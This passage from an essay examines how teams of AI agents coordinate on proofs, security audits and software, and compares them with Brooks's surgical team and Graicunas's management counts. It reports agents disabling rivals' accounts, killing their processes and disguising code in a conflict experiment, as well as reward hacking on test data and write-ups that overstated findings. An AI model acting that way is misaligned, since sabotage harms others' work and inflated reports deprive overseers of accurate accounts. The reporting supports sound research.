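It also wrote a lot of unnecessary material, which the agents cleaned up only after the researchers changed their prompts. Every contribution had to go through one queue to reach the main version of the code. While an agent's work waited, the main version could change so much that the work no longer fitted and had to go back for repair.

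### How Prove2Me divides a proof

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that removes most of the shared files. Every theorem statement has its own file, which nobody can edit after publication. An agent working on a hard theorem can assume smaller statements that are still unproved, and Lean then confirms that the theorem holds if they do. Each smaller statement becomes a new task, which another agent can take on without downloading the original theorem. When agents have proved all of them, the platform marks the original as proved.

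A statement that can't be edited can still be false. In one project, an agent based a proof on a lemma that a second agent then disproved. The first agent published a corrected lemma with the missing boundary condition, and the proof worked with it. Since nobody could edit the old lemma, it couldn't change unnoticed after a proof had used it.

A true statement can also differ from what the human meant, and Lean cannot detect this. Chen and colleagues cite an audit that found that only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to the original mathematics. On Prove2Me, a human has to confirm the main theorem, its definitions and the chosen milestones one by one before a project begins. To help, an agent that has seen only the Lean code translates each statement back into ordinary mathematics, and the human compares the translation with the source. Nobody has to read the thousands of smaller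 lemmas, because a bad lemma can waste an agent's time but cannot make a false theorem pass. The human's work therefore grows with the number of milestones, not the number of agents.

Six agents on two consumer subscriptions used Prove2Me to formalise a textbook on bandit algorithms in 13 days, for about $400 in subscription fees. They produced 151,000 lines of Lean, more than the 130,000 that Gloeckle and colleagues got from 30,000 agents. But the book was different and the models were newer, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of the platform cannot be separated from that of the models in these cases.

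### The first Fermat proof

Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in September 2026, gives better evidence about the record itself, because the agents first tried without Prove2Me. They made some early progress, but Anthropic found that they soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. *Prove2Me* (2026), by DAPLab, the Columbia University group behind the platform, adds that the agents duplicated work. The failed attempts contributed about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate.

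Prove2Me let the agents consult a graph of all the statements to see which were ready for work. Separate files sped up checking because Lean did not have to recompile everything when one proof changed. Each statement also had a plain-language description, so agents could search for results to reuse. The earlier attempts were not a controlled comparison, but the agents' failure in them to keep track of the project is the kind of problem a shared graph should solve.

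The run started on August 7. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. The researcher, Tianyi Peng, who had also helped design Prove2Me, occasionally set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish Mazur's theorem soon. The only mathematics humans wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The agents had to invent the other statements, and some were false.

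Other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it. On the ninth day they found a false one, corrected it and proved the whole branch that depended on it in less than three hours. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma after arguing that a certain case would work, but another agent computed it and found a counterexample. At 10 pm on August 17 an agent proved the last open statement, and the proof was complete within seconds.

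The platform had checked each proof only against the statements that proof relied on, so the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform the next morning. A day later, the team successfully built everything as a single project.

Working in isolation made the result repetitive, though, because an agent that cannot see other agents' files may prove again what they have already proved. About two weeks later, Claude compared the proof with human-written Lean code and estimated that roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files matched a statement in another proof file word for word. About a fifth of the lines were copies, and one basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files.

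The proof was also fragile. Fixed statements protected the agents from one another's changes, but every file still depended on Lean and on Mathlib, its main library. Upgrading both meant changing 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repairs. That matters little for a proof that only has to be correct, but it would be a serious problem in software that people have to maintain, where the same bug might turn up in 300 places.

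### A thousand agents and a database

In the November repeat, Anthropic replaced Prove2Me with general-purpose tools, namely the database of tasks and notes, and a code repository where a grader checked each submission. Martin says the database could handle a thousand agents writing at once. A record of who owns which task also prevents collisions like the one Mieczkowski and colleagues saw, in which three agents started on the same function.

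No researcher steered the team, but the harness automatically sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time remaining, each with some encouragement to keep going. The finished proof was one-seventh the length of the first proof.

The repeat was about nine times as fast, taking 28.7 hours instead of 11 days. The second team wrote roughly a third as many tokens and wrote them about three times as fast, at about 70 million an hour for the whole team, compared with 23 million in the first run. If "dozens" of agents means fewer than a hundred, the second team was more than ten times as large, and its agents each wrote less than a third as much per hour as those in the first run. They may have spent the time waiting for Lean or for lemmas that others had not finished, which uses no tokens, so the lower rate isn't necessarily waste. But it does mean that the ninefold gain is a poor guide to what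 extra agents add.

The run shows that a thousand agents can complete a large, closely connected piece of work through a shared record, without a specialised platform or a human to settle disputes. It is weaker evidence about how well this approach works on other problems. Besides the 47 lemmas from the first run, the agents started with 59 milestones towards the theorem, so somebody had already divided the work into its main parts. Mathematicians had also known the proof for three decades. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project to formalise the theorem, points out in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the first run followed a 1995 account of the proof by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor.

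The model had also changed, and neither run varied only the team size. A fairer test would give teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents the same model, tools and starting lemmas. The 1,000 agents might finish only slightly sooner than the 100, because some lemmas can't be proved until others are.

### Axiom's proof and its broken interfaces

The company Axiom Math formalized a much longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The agents began with a blueprint of the proof. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues count 100 milestones and 715 papers and books behind the finished version in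 *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

They also name 31 human contributors, while Anthropic describes a single researcher giving occasional instructions. Some of the 31 probably built tools, and the longer proof may have needed more people, but the project still did not have one person leading a team of agents.

Axiom's project also had to deal with faulty interfaces. The team had to use the published literature as its specification, and that literature contained 34 noteworthy problems as well as many misprints and missing conditions. The most serious problem concerned a result called the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which the team needed an alternative argument. Brooks had worried about this kind of imperfect interface in 1975. Lean exposed the errors by rejecting the faulty steps. Without such a check, agents could have kept building on those errors.

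Axiom's next project suggests that agents can avoid the repetition in the Fermat files. *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (Axiom, November 2026) presents 16 million lines of Lean as one integrated library, based on a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Permanent tags link each piece of code to its place in the original text. The source was unusually helpful because mathematicians had been organising it as a single reference since 2005.

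### Agents on a shared forum

Agents searching software for security flaws depend on one another's work less than agents writing a proof do, because missing one flaw does not prevent the discovery of another. In its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which ones were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular parts of the code.

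With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. That is about 10 flaws per million tokens for the team and 3 for the independent agents. But about half of the flaws the team found were outside the core code, where the independent agents had not been told to look. Anthropic judged the two methods comparable per token when counting only flaws in the core code.

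It is unclear whether the forum helped, because the team could search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find, and independent agents with the same freedom might have done just as well. But the team's agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, as one would hope with a shared record. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so a director with enough money might use both.

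Anthropic then tried a project with far more connections between its parts. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, using a forum and a shared repository. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of contributions that reached the main version fell steeply as the teams grew. Eighty Opus 4.6 agents submitted 980 contributions and left most of them unmerged. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their work merged, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents merged most of their work while also working extensively in the same files.

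The games were bad whichever model built them. They did not run at human speed, and their interfaces were baffling. Assigning roles or appointing a "CEO" agent made little difference. A high merge rate shows only that the contributions fit together as code, so the resulting game may still be one that nobody wants to play.

Copies of one model can also collide in a shared record because they tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game test, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. A record also omits anything the agents don't write down. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, with the decisive facts spread among them. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The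 agents in the groups could talk to each other, but they either didn't share facts that only they had or deferred to the apparent consensus, so a shared database would probably not have fixed the problem.

### Conflicting goals in one codebase

A shared record does not help when agents have incompatible instructions. Anthropic asked three agents to rewrite the same server program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. All the models tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed the others' programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's.

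Newer models mostly recovered from the conflict. Over 120 runs, Mythos 5 reached a truce 98% of the time, often after agents left apologies and explanations in the files or in the notes attached to code changes. Some agents proposed a performance contest to choose the language. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out, or did not end at all. The shared files helped agents make peace, but they contained no information about which language the humans wanted.

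A director could accidentally create a milder version of this. If the director tells one agent in the running example to reproduce the paper faithfully and another to get the lowest possible error, they will make conflicting changes to the training code even though both are following their instructions.

### How far research meets the conditions

Shared records have worked best where the work could be split into separate pieces, the interfaces stayed fixed and a computer could check each piece. The three agents rewriting the server all had to work on the same piece. The game could be split into files, but no program could test whether it was fun.

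The running example meets these conditions better than most research. The 40 variations are separate, and each agent can add one row to a table with its settings, its error rate and a note on anything odd. The shared evaluation code is the interface. If an agent finds a mistake in it after 25 variations, all 25 may have to run again, which costs about $210 in tokens, and the researcher will have wasted more than four hours of checking. So it is worth having one agent match the paper's main result before the others start, even though this leaves 39 agents idle for four hours.

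Automatic checking is harder to arrange. A program can confirm that a run finished and recompute the error rate from the saved model, but it cannot detect whether the agent misread the paper. A score is sometimes enough, as it was for the digit-recognition programs in Park and colleagues' experiments, but relying on one also risks reward hacking. If an agent trains its model on the test data, by mistake or on purpose, the table will list that variation as the best.

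More open-ended research also lacks a fixed goal. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem stayed the same throughout, whereas researchers often learn what to ask from their early results. If the paper's improvement turns out to come entirely from its choice of data, the interesting question is no longer whether the method still works on a larger model, and half the planned variations may be pointless. The agents can keep filling in the table, but someone who understands the whole project has to notice that the question has changed, rewrite the tasks and decide which finished rows still count.

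## Chief programmer teams and agents in the supporting roles

Mills wanted the expert who understands the whole project to also write its most important parts. Agents can fill most of the supporting jobs for a few dollars each. They can also do much of the expert's job, so it is now less clear what the human should still do personally.

### Ten people around one programmer

The proposal drew heavily on measurements of how much programmers differ. Brooks cited a study of experienced programmers by Sackman, Erikson and Grant, in which the best were about ten times as productive as the worst and wrote programs that were about five times as good on speed and memory use. Those with more experience did not perform better. A best-to-worst ratio overstates the usual gap, because one very slow programmer can produce it. But even a threefold gap would make it wasteful to reward the best programmers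 by promoting them out of programming.

Brooks first considered a crude remedy. If the 25 managers of a 200-person project are its best programmers, the company could fire the other 175 people and put the managers back to work. But 25 people are too many for a small team and far too few for a big system, since even the original 200 would have needed 25 years for Operating System/360. Mills got around this by leaving the design to one or two people and surrounding them with help. Brooks imagined the full team as ten people:

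| Role | Job |
|---|---|
| Surgeon (Mills's chief programmer) | Specifies, designs, codes and tests the program, and writes its documentation |
| Copilot | Knows all the code, argues about the design, deals with other teams and can replace the surgeon |
| Administrator | Looks after money, people, space and machines |
| Editor | Reworks the surgeon's draft documentation and sees it through production |
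| Two secretaries | Work for the administrator and the editor |
| Program clerk | Files every version of the program and the output of every run |
| Toolsmith | Builds and maintains whatever tools the surgeon wants |
| Tester | Writes test cases, including ones meant to break the program |
| Language lawyer | Knows the obscure corners of the programming language, and can serve two or three surgeons |

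Mills considered the clerk's job vital. He wanted to turn programming "from private art to public practice", where the whole team could see every run and owned every program. The clerk kept the files as a shared record, partly on paper.

Ten people who all deal with one another need 45 channels, but nine are enough if the secretaries deal with their own bosses and everyone else deals with the surgeon. In an ordinary pair of programmers, each owns half the program, and they have to bargain over things like memory space. Brooks thought it was better for the surgeon and copilot to both know the whole program, and for the surgeon to decide when they disagree.

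Larger projects need many such teams. Brooks reasoned that if 200 people worked in 20 teams, only the 20 surgeons would have to coordinate, which leaves 190 pairs of people instead of 19,900. But 20 surgeons can still design 20 parts that don't belong together, so Brooks put a system architect above them to design the whole from the top down. The surgeons then lose a large part of their original job, which was deciding what the whole system does.

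### One design, many hands

Brooks cared about the surgeon mainly because of what he called conceptual integrity, the quality of a design that seems to come from one mind. His example was the cathedral at Reims, where eight generations of builders each gave up some of their own ideas to keep to the first plan. Most other cathedrals mix the styles of the generations that built them. Brooks thought conceptual integrity mattered more than anything else in system design, because it makes a system easy to use. He would rather leave out a good feature than include it where it did not fit.

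One person cannot write a very large system, so Brooks separated architecture from implementation. The architecture is everything the user has to know, and the implementation is how the system does it. A clock's architecture is its face, hands and winding knob. A child who has learned to read one clock can read any other, whatever mechanism is inside.

Brooks's evidence came from his own mistake. A manager with ten architects offered to have them write the external specifications for Operating System/360 in ten months, three months longer than the schedule allowed. A second manager offered to have his 150 implementers do it on time, and pointed out that they would otherwise sit idle for ten months. Brooks gave the job to the implementers. They finished three months late anyway, and he estimated that the incoherence of the result added a year to debugging. This is a single case, and nobody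 knows how the ten architects would have done.

A director of agents is under much less of this pressure, and can work on a specification alone for a week, or have one agent do it, while 150 others wait. The director may well still be tempted to put them to work early, since a large idle fleet looks like waste even when it costs nothing. Brooks also had to answer the charge that his architects were an aristocracy and everyone else was a cog. He replied that implementation is creative work too. Agents have no morale to protect, but a related worry still applies, because good design ideas often come from the people building the parts, and a strict surgeon or director may never hear them.

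### The New York Times trial

The main evidence for Mills's team comes from IBM's first major trial of it, a project to build an information system for The New York Times. F. Terry Baker of IBM described the project in a 1972 article, which IBM's *Spacelab Software Development and Integration Concepts Study Report* (1973) reprints. Journalists could use the system's 64 terminals to search an index of articles, read abstracts, and view the full text on microfiche through television cameras.

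The project took 132 man-months over about two years and produced 83,324 lines of source code, including job-control statements. Excluding time spent on requirements analysis, the team wrote 35 lines per person per day. Baker thought teams like this could probably double normal productivity, although he gave no figures for the projects he had in mind. The part of the system that maintained the files passed its acceptance test without an error and then ran for more than a year without one. Five weeks of testing found some small errors in the rest, mostly in the newest code.

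*Chief Programmer Team* (Baker, 2002) describes the chief as personally responsible for all aspects of developing a project, but the chief did not write most of the program. Of the 64.5 man-months spent on detailed design, coding and testing, the chief programmer worked 12, less than a fifth, and the backup programmer (Brooks's copilot) worked 14. Eleven people took part. The two leaders built the file structures and the control code, and the others then added functions. Four programmers stayed for less than five months each, and Baker reported that the three who joined late to extend the main program quickly learned enough to be useful.

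It is unclear how much of the success came from having a chief. Baker admitted that the team was relatively experienced and performed above average. It also combined four techniques: the division of labour around the chief, the clerk's library, structured programming (which replaces jumps between distant parts of a program with a few simple patterns), and writing the top-level control code before the details. Any of the last three could have reduced errors under an ordinary manager. IBM's *Improved Programming Technologies* (1974) lists chief programmer teams and structured programming separately among its six techniques, so a customer could adopt structured programming without a chief programmer team. Baker also classed only 6% of the code as difficult, meaning that it had many connections to other parts.

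Brooks called it a single, small-scale test. Baker left open whether the method would work on large projects. He suggested that a first team could design the system and build its core, and that the team's members would then lead their own teams.

### Weinberg's rival and the decline of the chief

Gerald Weinberg had proposed nearly the opposite in *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971). In his egoless team, members routinely read one another's code, make decisions together, and let leadership pass to whoever suits the task. Weinberg thought programmers missed errors in their own work because they were attached to it. Both he and Mills wanted everyone's code to be open to the team, but they differed over who should decide what to do with it.

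Marilyn Mantei compared the two kinds of team in 1981, mostly by applying earlier experiments on small groups to programming. She concluded that a centralised team suits simple work and tight deadlines because it finishes sooner. A decentralised team talks more and takes longer, but its members are more satisfied and it does better on difficult problems. This conclusion was awkward for Mills, who had designed his team so that the best programmer could handle the hardest parts. Mantei also described a compromise in which a project leader directs a few senior programmers, who each lead some juniors. She had not tested these structures on real software projects, so her conclusions are informed predictions.

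The chief programmer team faded for more practical reasons. It needed a chief who was a superb programmer and could also manage people and deal with customers, and Baker conceded that choosing one might be harder than IBM had expected. It also depended heavily on that one person. A contributor to C2 Wiki's *Chief Programmer Team* calls the chief the weak link because the whole team relies on the chief to know when to ask for help. In Baker's trial, the backup ran the project successfully for a time while the chief was away, which partly answers that criticism.

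Meanwhile, software was taking over the supporting jobs. Northeastern University's *The Surgical Team* notes that version control systems replaced the program clerk and that computers now handle the secretaries' filing and letters. *Surgical Team or Motley Crew of Adventurers?* (2007) argues that good off-the-shelf tools had nearly ended the need for a full-time toolsmith, and that specialists such as language lawyers are more useful when they move between teams. By then a surgeon needed perhaps two or three helpers, so the team looked much like any other small team.

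### The ten roles with agents

Agents have merged several of the remaining jobs into one. The model that writes the code also provides expertise in the programming language, so the team no longer needs a separate language lawyer. McKinney now produces large amounts of code in Go, a language he has never written by hand. The same agent can draft the documentation, write small tools for itself and file its own work. The harness does part of the administrator's job by allocating machines and stopping agents that run too long, though the director still has to approve the spending.

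The copilot is worth keeping separate, because an agent that reviews its own design tends to miss what it missed the first time. A second model is less likely to miss the same problems as the first. According to Posit, where McKinney works, he pays for plans from both OpenAI and Anthropic and uses the OpenAI one almost exclusively for code review and planning. In the running example, a fresh agent can read all 100,000 tokens of background for only 80 cents and then criticise the specification. But an agent is a poor substitute for a human copilot if the director falls ill, because it could take over the code but would have only the reasons for the design that the director had typed.

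Testing is now split between agents and the human director. Agents write most of the individual tests, but if one agent misunderstands the task and writes both the program and its tests, the tests will pass even though the program is wrong. In his compiler project, Carlini put most of his effort into tests and feedback, and this is probably the supporting job a director has most reason to keep.

Agent teams need some jobs that Brooks's surgical team did not. Someone has to write briefings for workers that start with no memory, and someone has to check that the workers have not cheated, whereas Brooks's surgeon could usually trust the program clerk to be honest. The test in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) needed three extra agents to support a single pair. One read every instruction sent to the agent that wrote code, another read every report it sent back, and a third, the "Liaison",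 answered questions about how the coding was going. After each run, an auditor looked for results obtained by breaking the rules.

Copying agents also removes one of the two reasons for having a chief. Mills wanted to make the most of a scarce expert, but a director who has one excellent agent can have a hundred equally good ones, so there is no tenfold gap between the best worker and the worst. The other reason, that a design should come from one mind, still applies. A hundred copies of a model are not one mind in Brooks's sense, because each has read different files and been given different instructions. They may well share habits, but they can still make conflicting choices.

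### The Surgical Team Model

Tokens per agent rose in teams of more than about eight agents, which persuaded Wu and colleagues that larger teams need more structure. Their system, the Surgical Team Model, borrows Brooks's metaphor. A coordinator divides a task, assigns the parts to specialists in areas such as design, coding and testing, and combines the results. The specialists communicate mostly with the coordinator, which keeps the number of channels down.

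They tested it on five small web applications, such as an online shop and a birthday reminder. The rivals were MetaGPT, which gives agents the roles of a software company, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. These were two separate comparisons, and the Surgical Team Model got different scores in each:

| Average over five tasks | MetaGPT | Surgical team | Claude Code | Surgical team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
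| Required functions completed | 51% | 84% | 82.0% | 85.7% |
| Working lines of code | 143 | 386 | 765 | 697 |
| Tokens | 1,896 | 7,637 | 7,280 | 7,437 |
| Seconds | 24 | 136 | 160 | 215 |

The surgical team beat MetaGPT by a wide margin, but it used four times as many tokens and almost six times as much time, so it may have done better just because it worked for longer. MetaGPT produced more working lines per token. Against Claude Code, the surgical team used about the same number of tokens and completed 3.7 points more of the required functions. It did better on three tasks, tied on one and did very slightly worse on the last, but five tasks are too few to rule out luck. It also ran for longer than Claude Code, mostly because one task took it more than twice as long.

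Some of the figures are hard to believe. The surgical team completed 78% of the equipment-lending application in one comparison and 100% in the other. On another task, Claude Code supposedly produced 1,070 working lines of code with 1,174 tokens in total, hardly more than one token per line. The token count is probably missing a digit, and the averages include that row.

A bigger problem is that the Surgical Team Model has no surgeon. Its coordinator assigns the design and the code to specialists instead of writing the critical part itself. Brooks would have considered this a conventional team, so the results provide little evidence about whether one expert should do the important work. Wu and colleagues also did not test the model with growing numbers of agents, although that was the problem they set out to solve. They base their claim that it scales on a count of communication channels,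 which they acknowledge does not predict total cost.

### Does the human still operate?

Programmers who have written about this disagree. An essay quoted in Conffab's *Code like a surgeon* rejects the common prediction that AI will turn everyone into a manager: "A surgeon isn't a manager, they do the actual work!" On this view, agents do the preparation and the side jobs, and the human keeps the part that needs the most skill. By contrast, Ronacher (2025), who created the Flask web framework, was using Claude Code almost entirely hands-off by June 2025, and found that he preferred leading a "virtual programmer intern" to typing the code himself.

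McKinney's position is between these. He says he basically no longer writes code, and he uses more than 10 billion tokens a month. By Brooks's definition, he has given up most of the surgeon's work. But he argues that the surgeon's judgement matters more than ever, based on Brooks's distinction in the 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet" between essential complexity, which belongs to the problem itself, and accidental complexity, which comes from tools and methods. In McKinney's experience, agents are superb at removing accidental complexity but can't reliably tell it from the essential kind. They also create more accidental complexity as they work, for example by adding defensive code that nobody needs.

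He first ran into serious trouble at around 100,000 lines, when the agents on two of his projects began to "chase their own tails" in code that earlier agents had written. He expects the projects to become unworkable within the next 100,000 or 200,000 lines. At ten tokens a line, 100,000 lines is about a million tokens, so part of the difficulty may be that no agent can reliably take in the whole program at once. The New York Times system was nearly as long, and its chief could not reread it every day either, but had seen it grow and knew why the parts were there.

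Size alone cannot be the barrier, since Axiom's Stacks Project library is 160 times as long. But Axiom's agents had a computer to check every step, and they worked from a well-organised source, so somebody else had already supplied the conceptual integrity.

McKinney also complains that when code takes almost no effort to write, the usual reason for refusing a feature disappears, though each new feature still gives later agents more to read and more to break. Open-source projects are already receiving 3,000-line contributions that their senders have not fully read. Brooks wanted an architect who would leave out good ideas that did not fit the design, and an agent will not do this unless someone tells it what the program is for.

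The weaker of the two arguments is that agents cannot tell essential from accidental complexity. It rests on one programmer's experience with the models of early 2026, and that programmer, McKinney, writes that these problems may look quaint in two years and that he may be trying to justify his own relevance. The stronger argument is that someone has to decide what to build. Better models are much less likely to overturn it, because improving a model does not give it more information about what the director wants. The director does not have to type the code, but McKinney (2026) said on a podcast that people who cannot explain what is wrong with a piece of code will not get good results from agents. He suggests that computer science courses might come to resemble the study of literature, with students reading good software instead of writing it. It is an open question whether people can learn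 a chief programmer's judgement this way, and surgeons, on whom the role is modelled, do not train just by watching.

### Leaving the design to the team

A team of agents could also own the design jointly, discussing it as equals, as Weinberg wanted, and deferring to whichever member knows most. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this. In each test, four agents gave their own answers, discussed the question for four rounds, and then voted.

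Some tests came from research on human groups. In one, the team imagines that it has survived a yacht fire and ranks 15 items by how useful they would be at sea. The team's error is the distance between its ranking and an official one. The researchers gave one agent the experts' reasoning about every item. The team could have done as well as this agent by copying its ranking, but the team's error was 56% larger than the agent's own, and 59% larger when the team was told which agent was the expert. On a similar task about a crash on the Moon, the error was 79% larger when the team wasn't told and 82% larger when it was. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

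The transcripts show how this happened. In the Moon task, the expert explained that a portable heater was nearly useless because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their suits controlled the temperature. Another agent praised the argument and then proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams did worse the more they compromised and better the more they deferred to the expert. The problem grew as teams went from two agents to four to eight. Weinberg had worried about programmers who defended their work too stubbornly, whereas these agents compromised too readily.

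The tendency to average does help protect a team from a bad member. When the researchers told one member to sabotage the team with the worst possible ranking, the others diluted its advice too, and the team's result was barely worse. A team built around one surgeon lacks this protection if the surgeon is bad.

These tests used small models from 2024. Pappu and colleagues also ran stronger ones, up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks:

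| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

The paper's headline result is that teams lose up to 41% of their expert's performance. That figure compares the teams in the middle column with the last column, an ideal team that always picks a member with the right answer, and no real expert scores that well. The same teams did slightly worse than the best single model on four benchmarks and clearly worse on one. The abstract also applies the 41% to teams that knew who the expert was, but their largest loss was 24%, and they beat the best single model on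 four of the five benchmarks. However, the researchers chose the expert separately for each question, usually from the members that had answered correctly. This makes the result less impressive, since a director who could do the same would not need the team.

For agents, the results still favour Mills over Weinberg. A group of equals fails to use some of what its best member knows, even when it knows who that member is, whereas Brooks's surgeon could decide without a vote. Pappu and colleagues recommend assigning roles explicitly, which seems sensible, but they did not test a team in which one agent had the authority to decide, so their experiments don't show how much it would help.

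### Who chooses the next experiment

In AI research, the closest thing to a surgeon's skill is research taste, which Jaffe and Sherburn define as the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal measures experiment design and interpretation. A "Researcher" decides which experiments to run but never writes code, and a "Coder", always Claude Opus 4.8, carries them out and reports back. This reverses the division of labor in Brooks's surgical team, where the expert writes the code and the others support that work.

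The Researcher was either one of 20 models or one of 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Each of the eight tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts, had a score to improve and a limit of 40 hours on one processor. Models were compared with the best expert attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 typically reached the same score with less than half the computing time, making it 2.3 times as efficient. With only eight tasks, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.4 times. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and one with an expert cost $9,123.

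So a director who insists on choosing every experiment may be slowing the work down, at least when there is a clear score. The experts still did some things better. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

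None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a genuinely new component, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined published methods, 20% tuned an existing method, and 8% changed part of one. Neither the models nor the experts had much reason to invent anything in TasteVal, so it is weak evidence about whether invention is still up to the human.

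When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or a little more. The drop was not statistically significant, and the experts used for comparison had been able to see the score, so the models may look worse than they were. Most real research is more like the tasks with a hidden score, since researchers have to decide for themselves what would count as progress.

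Jaffe and Sherburn also let one agent do both jobs. Claude Opus 4.8 was about equally efficient alone and as a Researcher with a separate Coder, with ratios of 0.80 and 0.84, but working alone cost $101 a run instead of $190. For agents, giving the coding to a separate agent seems to have little value in itself. The lone agent was slightly more prone to chase random variation in the score, an error a copilot might catch.

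TasteVal doesn't test the choice of problem. Anthropic has tried to measure that with a separate test, TASTE, which asks models to pick the better of two proposals for safety research. Experienced researchers agree with its 92 answers about 77% of the time, and Claude Fable 5 managed 60%, where guessing would give 50%. But the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before they discussed their scores and dropped the ones they were unsure of, so a model's low score may be due as much to the lack of a clear right answer as to the model's poor judgment.

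Agents have done worse without a well-defined problem that allows steady improvement. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their findings. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original studies rejected both results.

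One training method and two questions are a small sample, and OpenAI's mathematical results show that agents can have new ideas when a computer can check them. The overstated write-ups are more worrying, because a director who no longer does the work learns about it mainly from reports and has to be able to tell whether a result is good or only well described.

The researcher in the running example can switch between operating and directing during the project. The evaluation code takes 3 of the 60 agent-hours, and all 40 variations depend on it, so it is the part to write personally, or at least to read line by line. An agent can write the rest of the code and, once there is an error rate to improve, probably choose the next variation as well as the researcher could. Before any of that, it would be worth running the standard method five times with different random starting points, as the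 best human experts in TasteVal did. That takes five agent-hours, or about $42, and shows how large a difference between two variations has to be to be believable.

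## Graicunas and the number of people one manager can lead

A researcher who leaves most of the code to agents still has to keep track of them all. Graicunas tried to count what a manager must keep in mind, and used the count to justify limiting each manager to four or five subordinates. He had studied accounting and mechanical engineering, according to Nickols. The British management writer Lyndall Urwick helped him with the 1933 paper.

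### Deriving the count

In Graicunas's example, a manager named Tom supervises Dick and Harry. Tom deals with each of them alone, which makes two relationships. He may also speak to Dick while Harry is present, or to Harry while Dick is present, and Graicunas counted these as two more because people behave differently in company. Tom also has to consider what Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick if the two are to work together while he is away. Two subordinates therefore give Tom six relationships.

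With n subordinates, the three kinds of relationship grow at very different rates:

- **Direct single relationships.** The manager has one with each subordinate, which makes n.
- **Cross relationships.** Each of the n subordinates has a view of the n − 1 others, which makes n(n − 1). This is twice Brooks's number of pairs, because Graicunas counted each direction separately.
- **Direct group relationships.** When the manager speaks to one subordinate, each of the other n − 1 may be present or absent, which allows 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations. In one of these nobody else is present, and the direct single relationships already cover that case. This leaves 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 for each subordinate, or n(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) in all.

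The total is

n + n(n − 1) + n(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) = n(2ⁿ⁻¹ + n − 1).

A manager with five subordinates has five direct single relationships and 5 × 4 = 20 cross relationships. Each subordinate can be accompanied by one or more of the other four in 2⁴ − 1 = 15 ways, which makes 5 × 15 = 75 group relationships. The total is 5 + 20 + 75 = 100.

| Subordinates | Direct single | Cross | Direct group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
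| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 |
| 6 | 6 | 30 | 186 | 222 |
| 8 | 8 | 56 | 1,016 | 1,080 |
| 12 | 12 | 132 | 24,564 | 24,708 |

The group relationships account for nearly all the growth. Without them, a manager of 12 would have 144 relationships instead of 24,708.

Graicunas also offered a smaller count, in which each pair and each group counts only once. In the reprint by Gulick and colleagues, this count gives 41 relationships for five subordinates and 4,161 for twelve. He thought the larger count was safer because nobody could say how much weight each kind of relationship deserved. Both counts grow exponentially with the number of subordinates.

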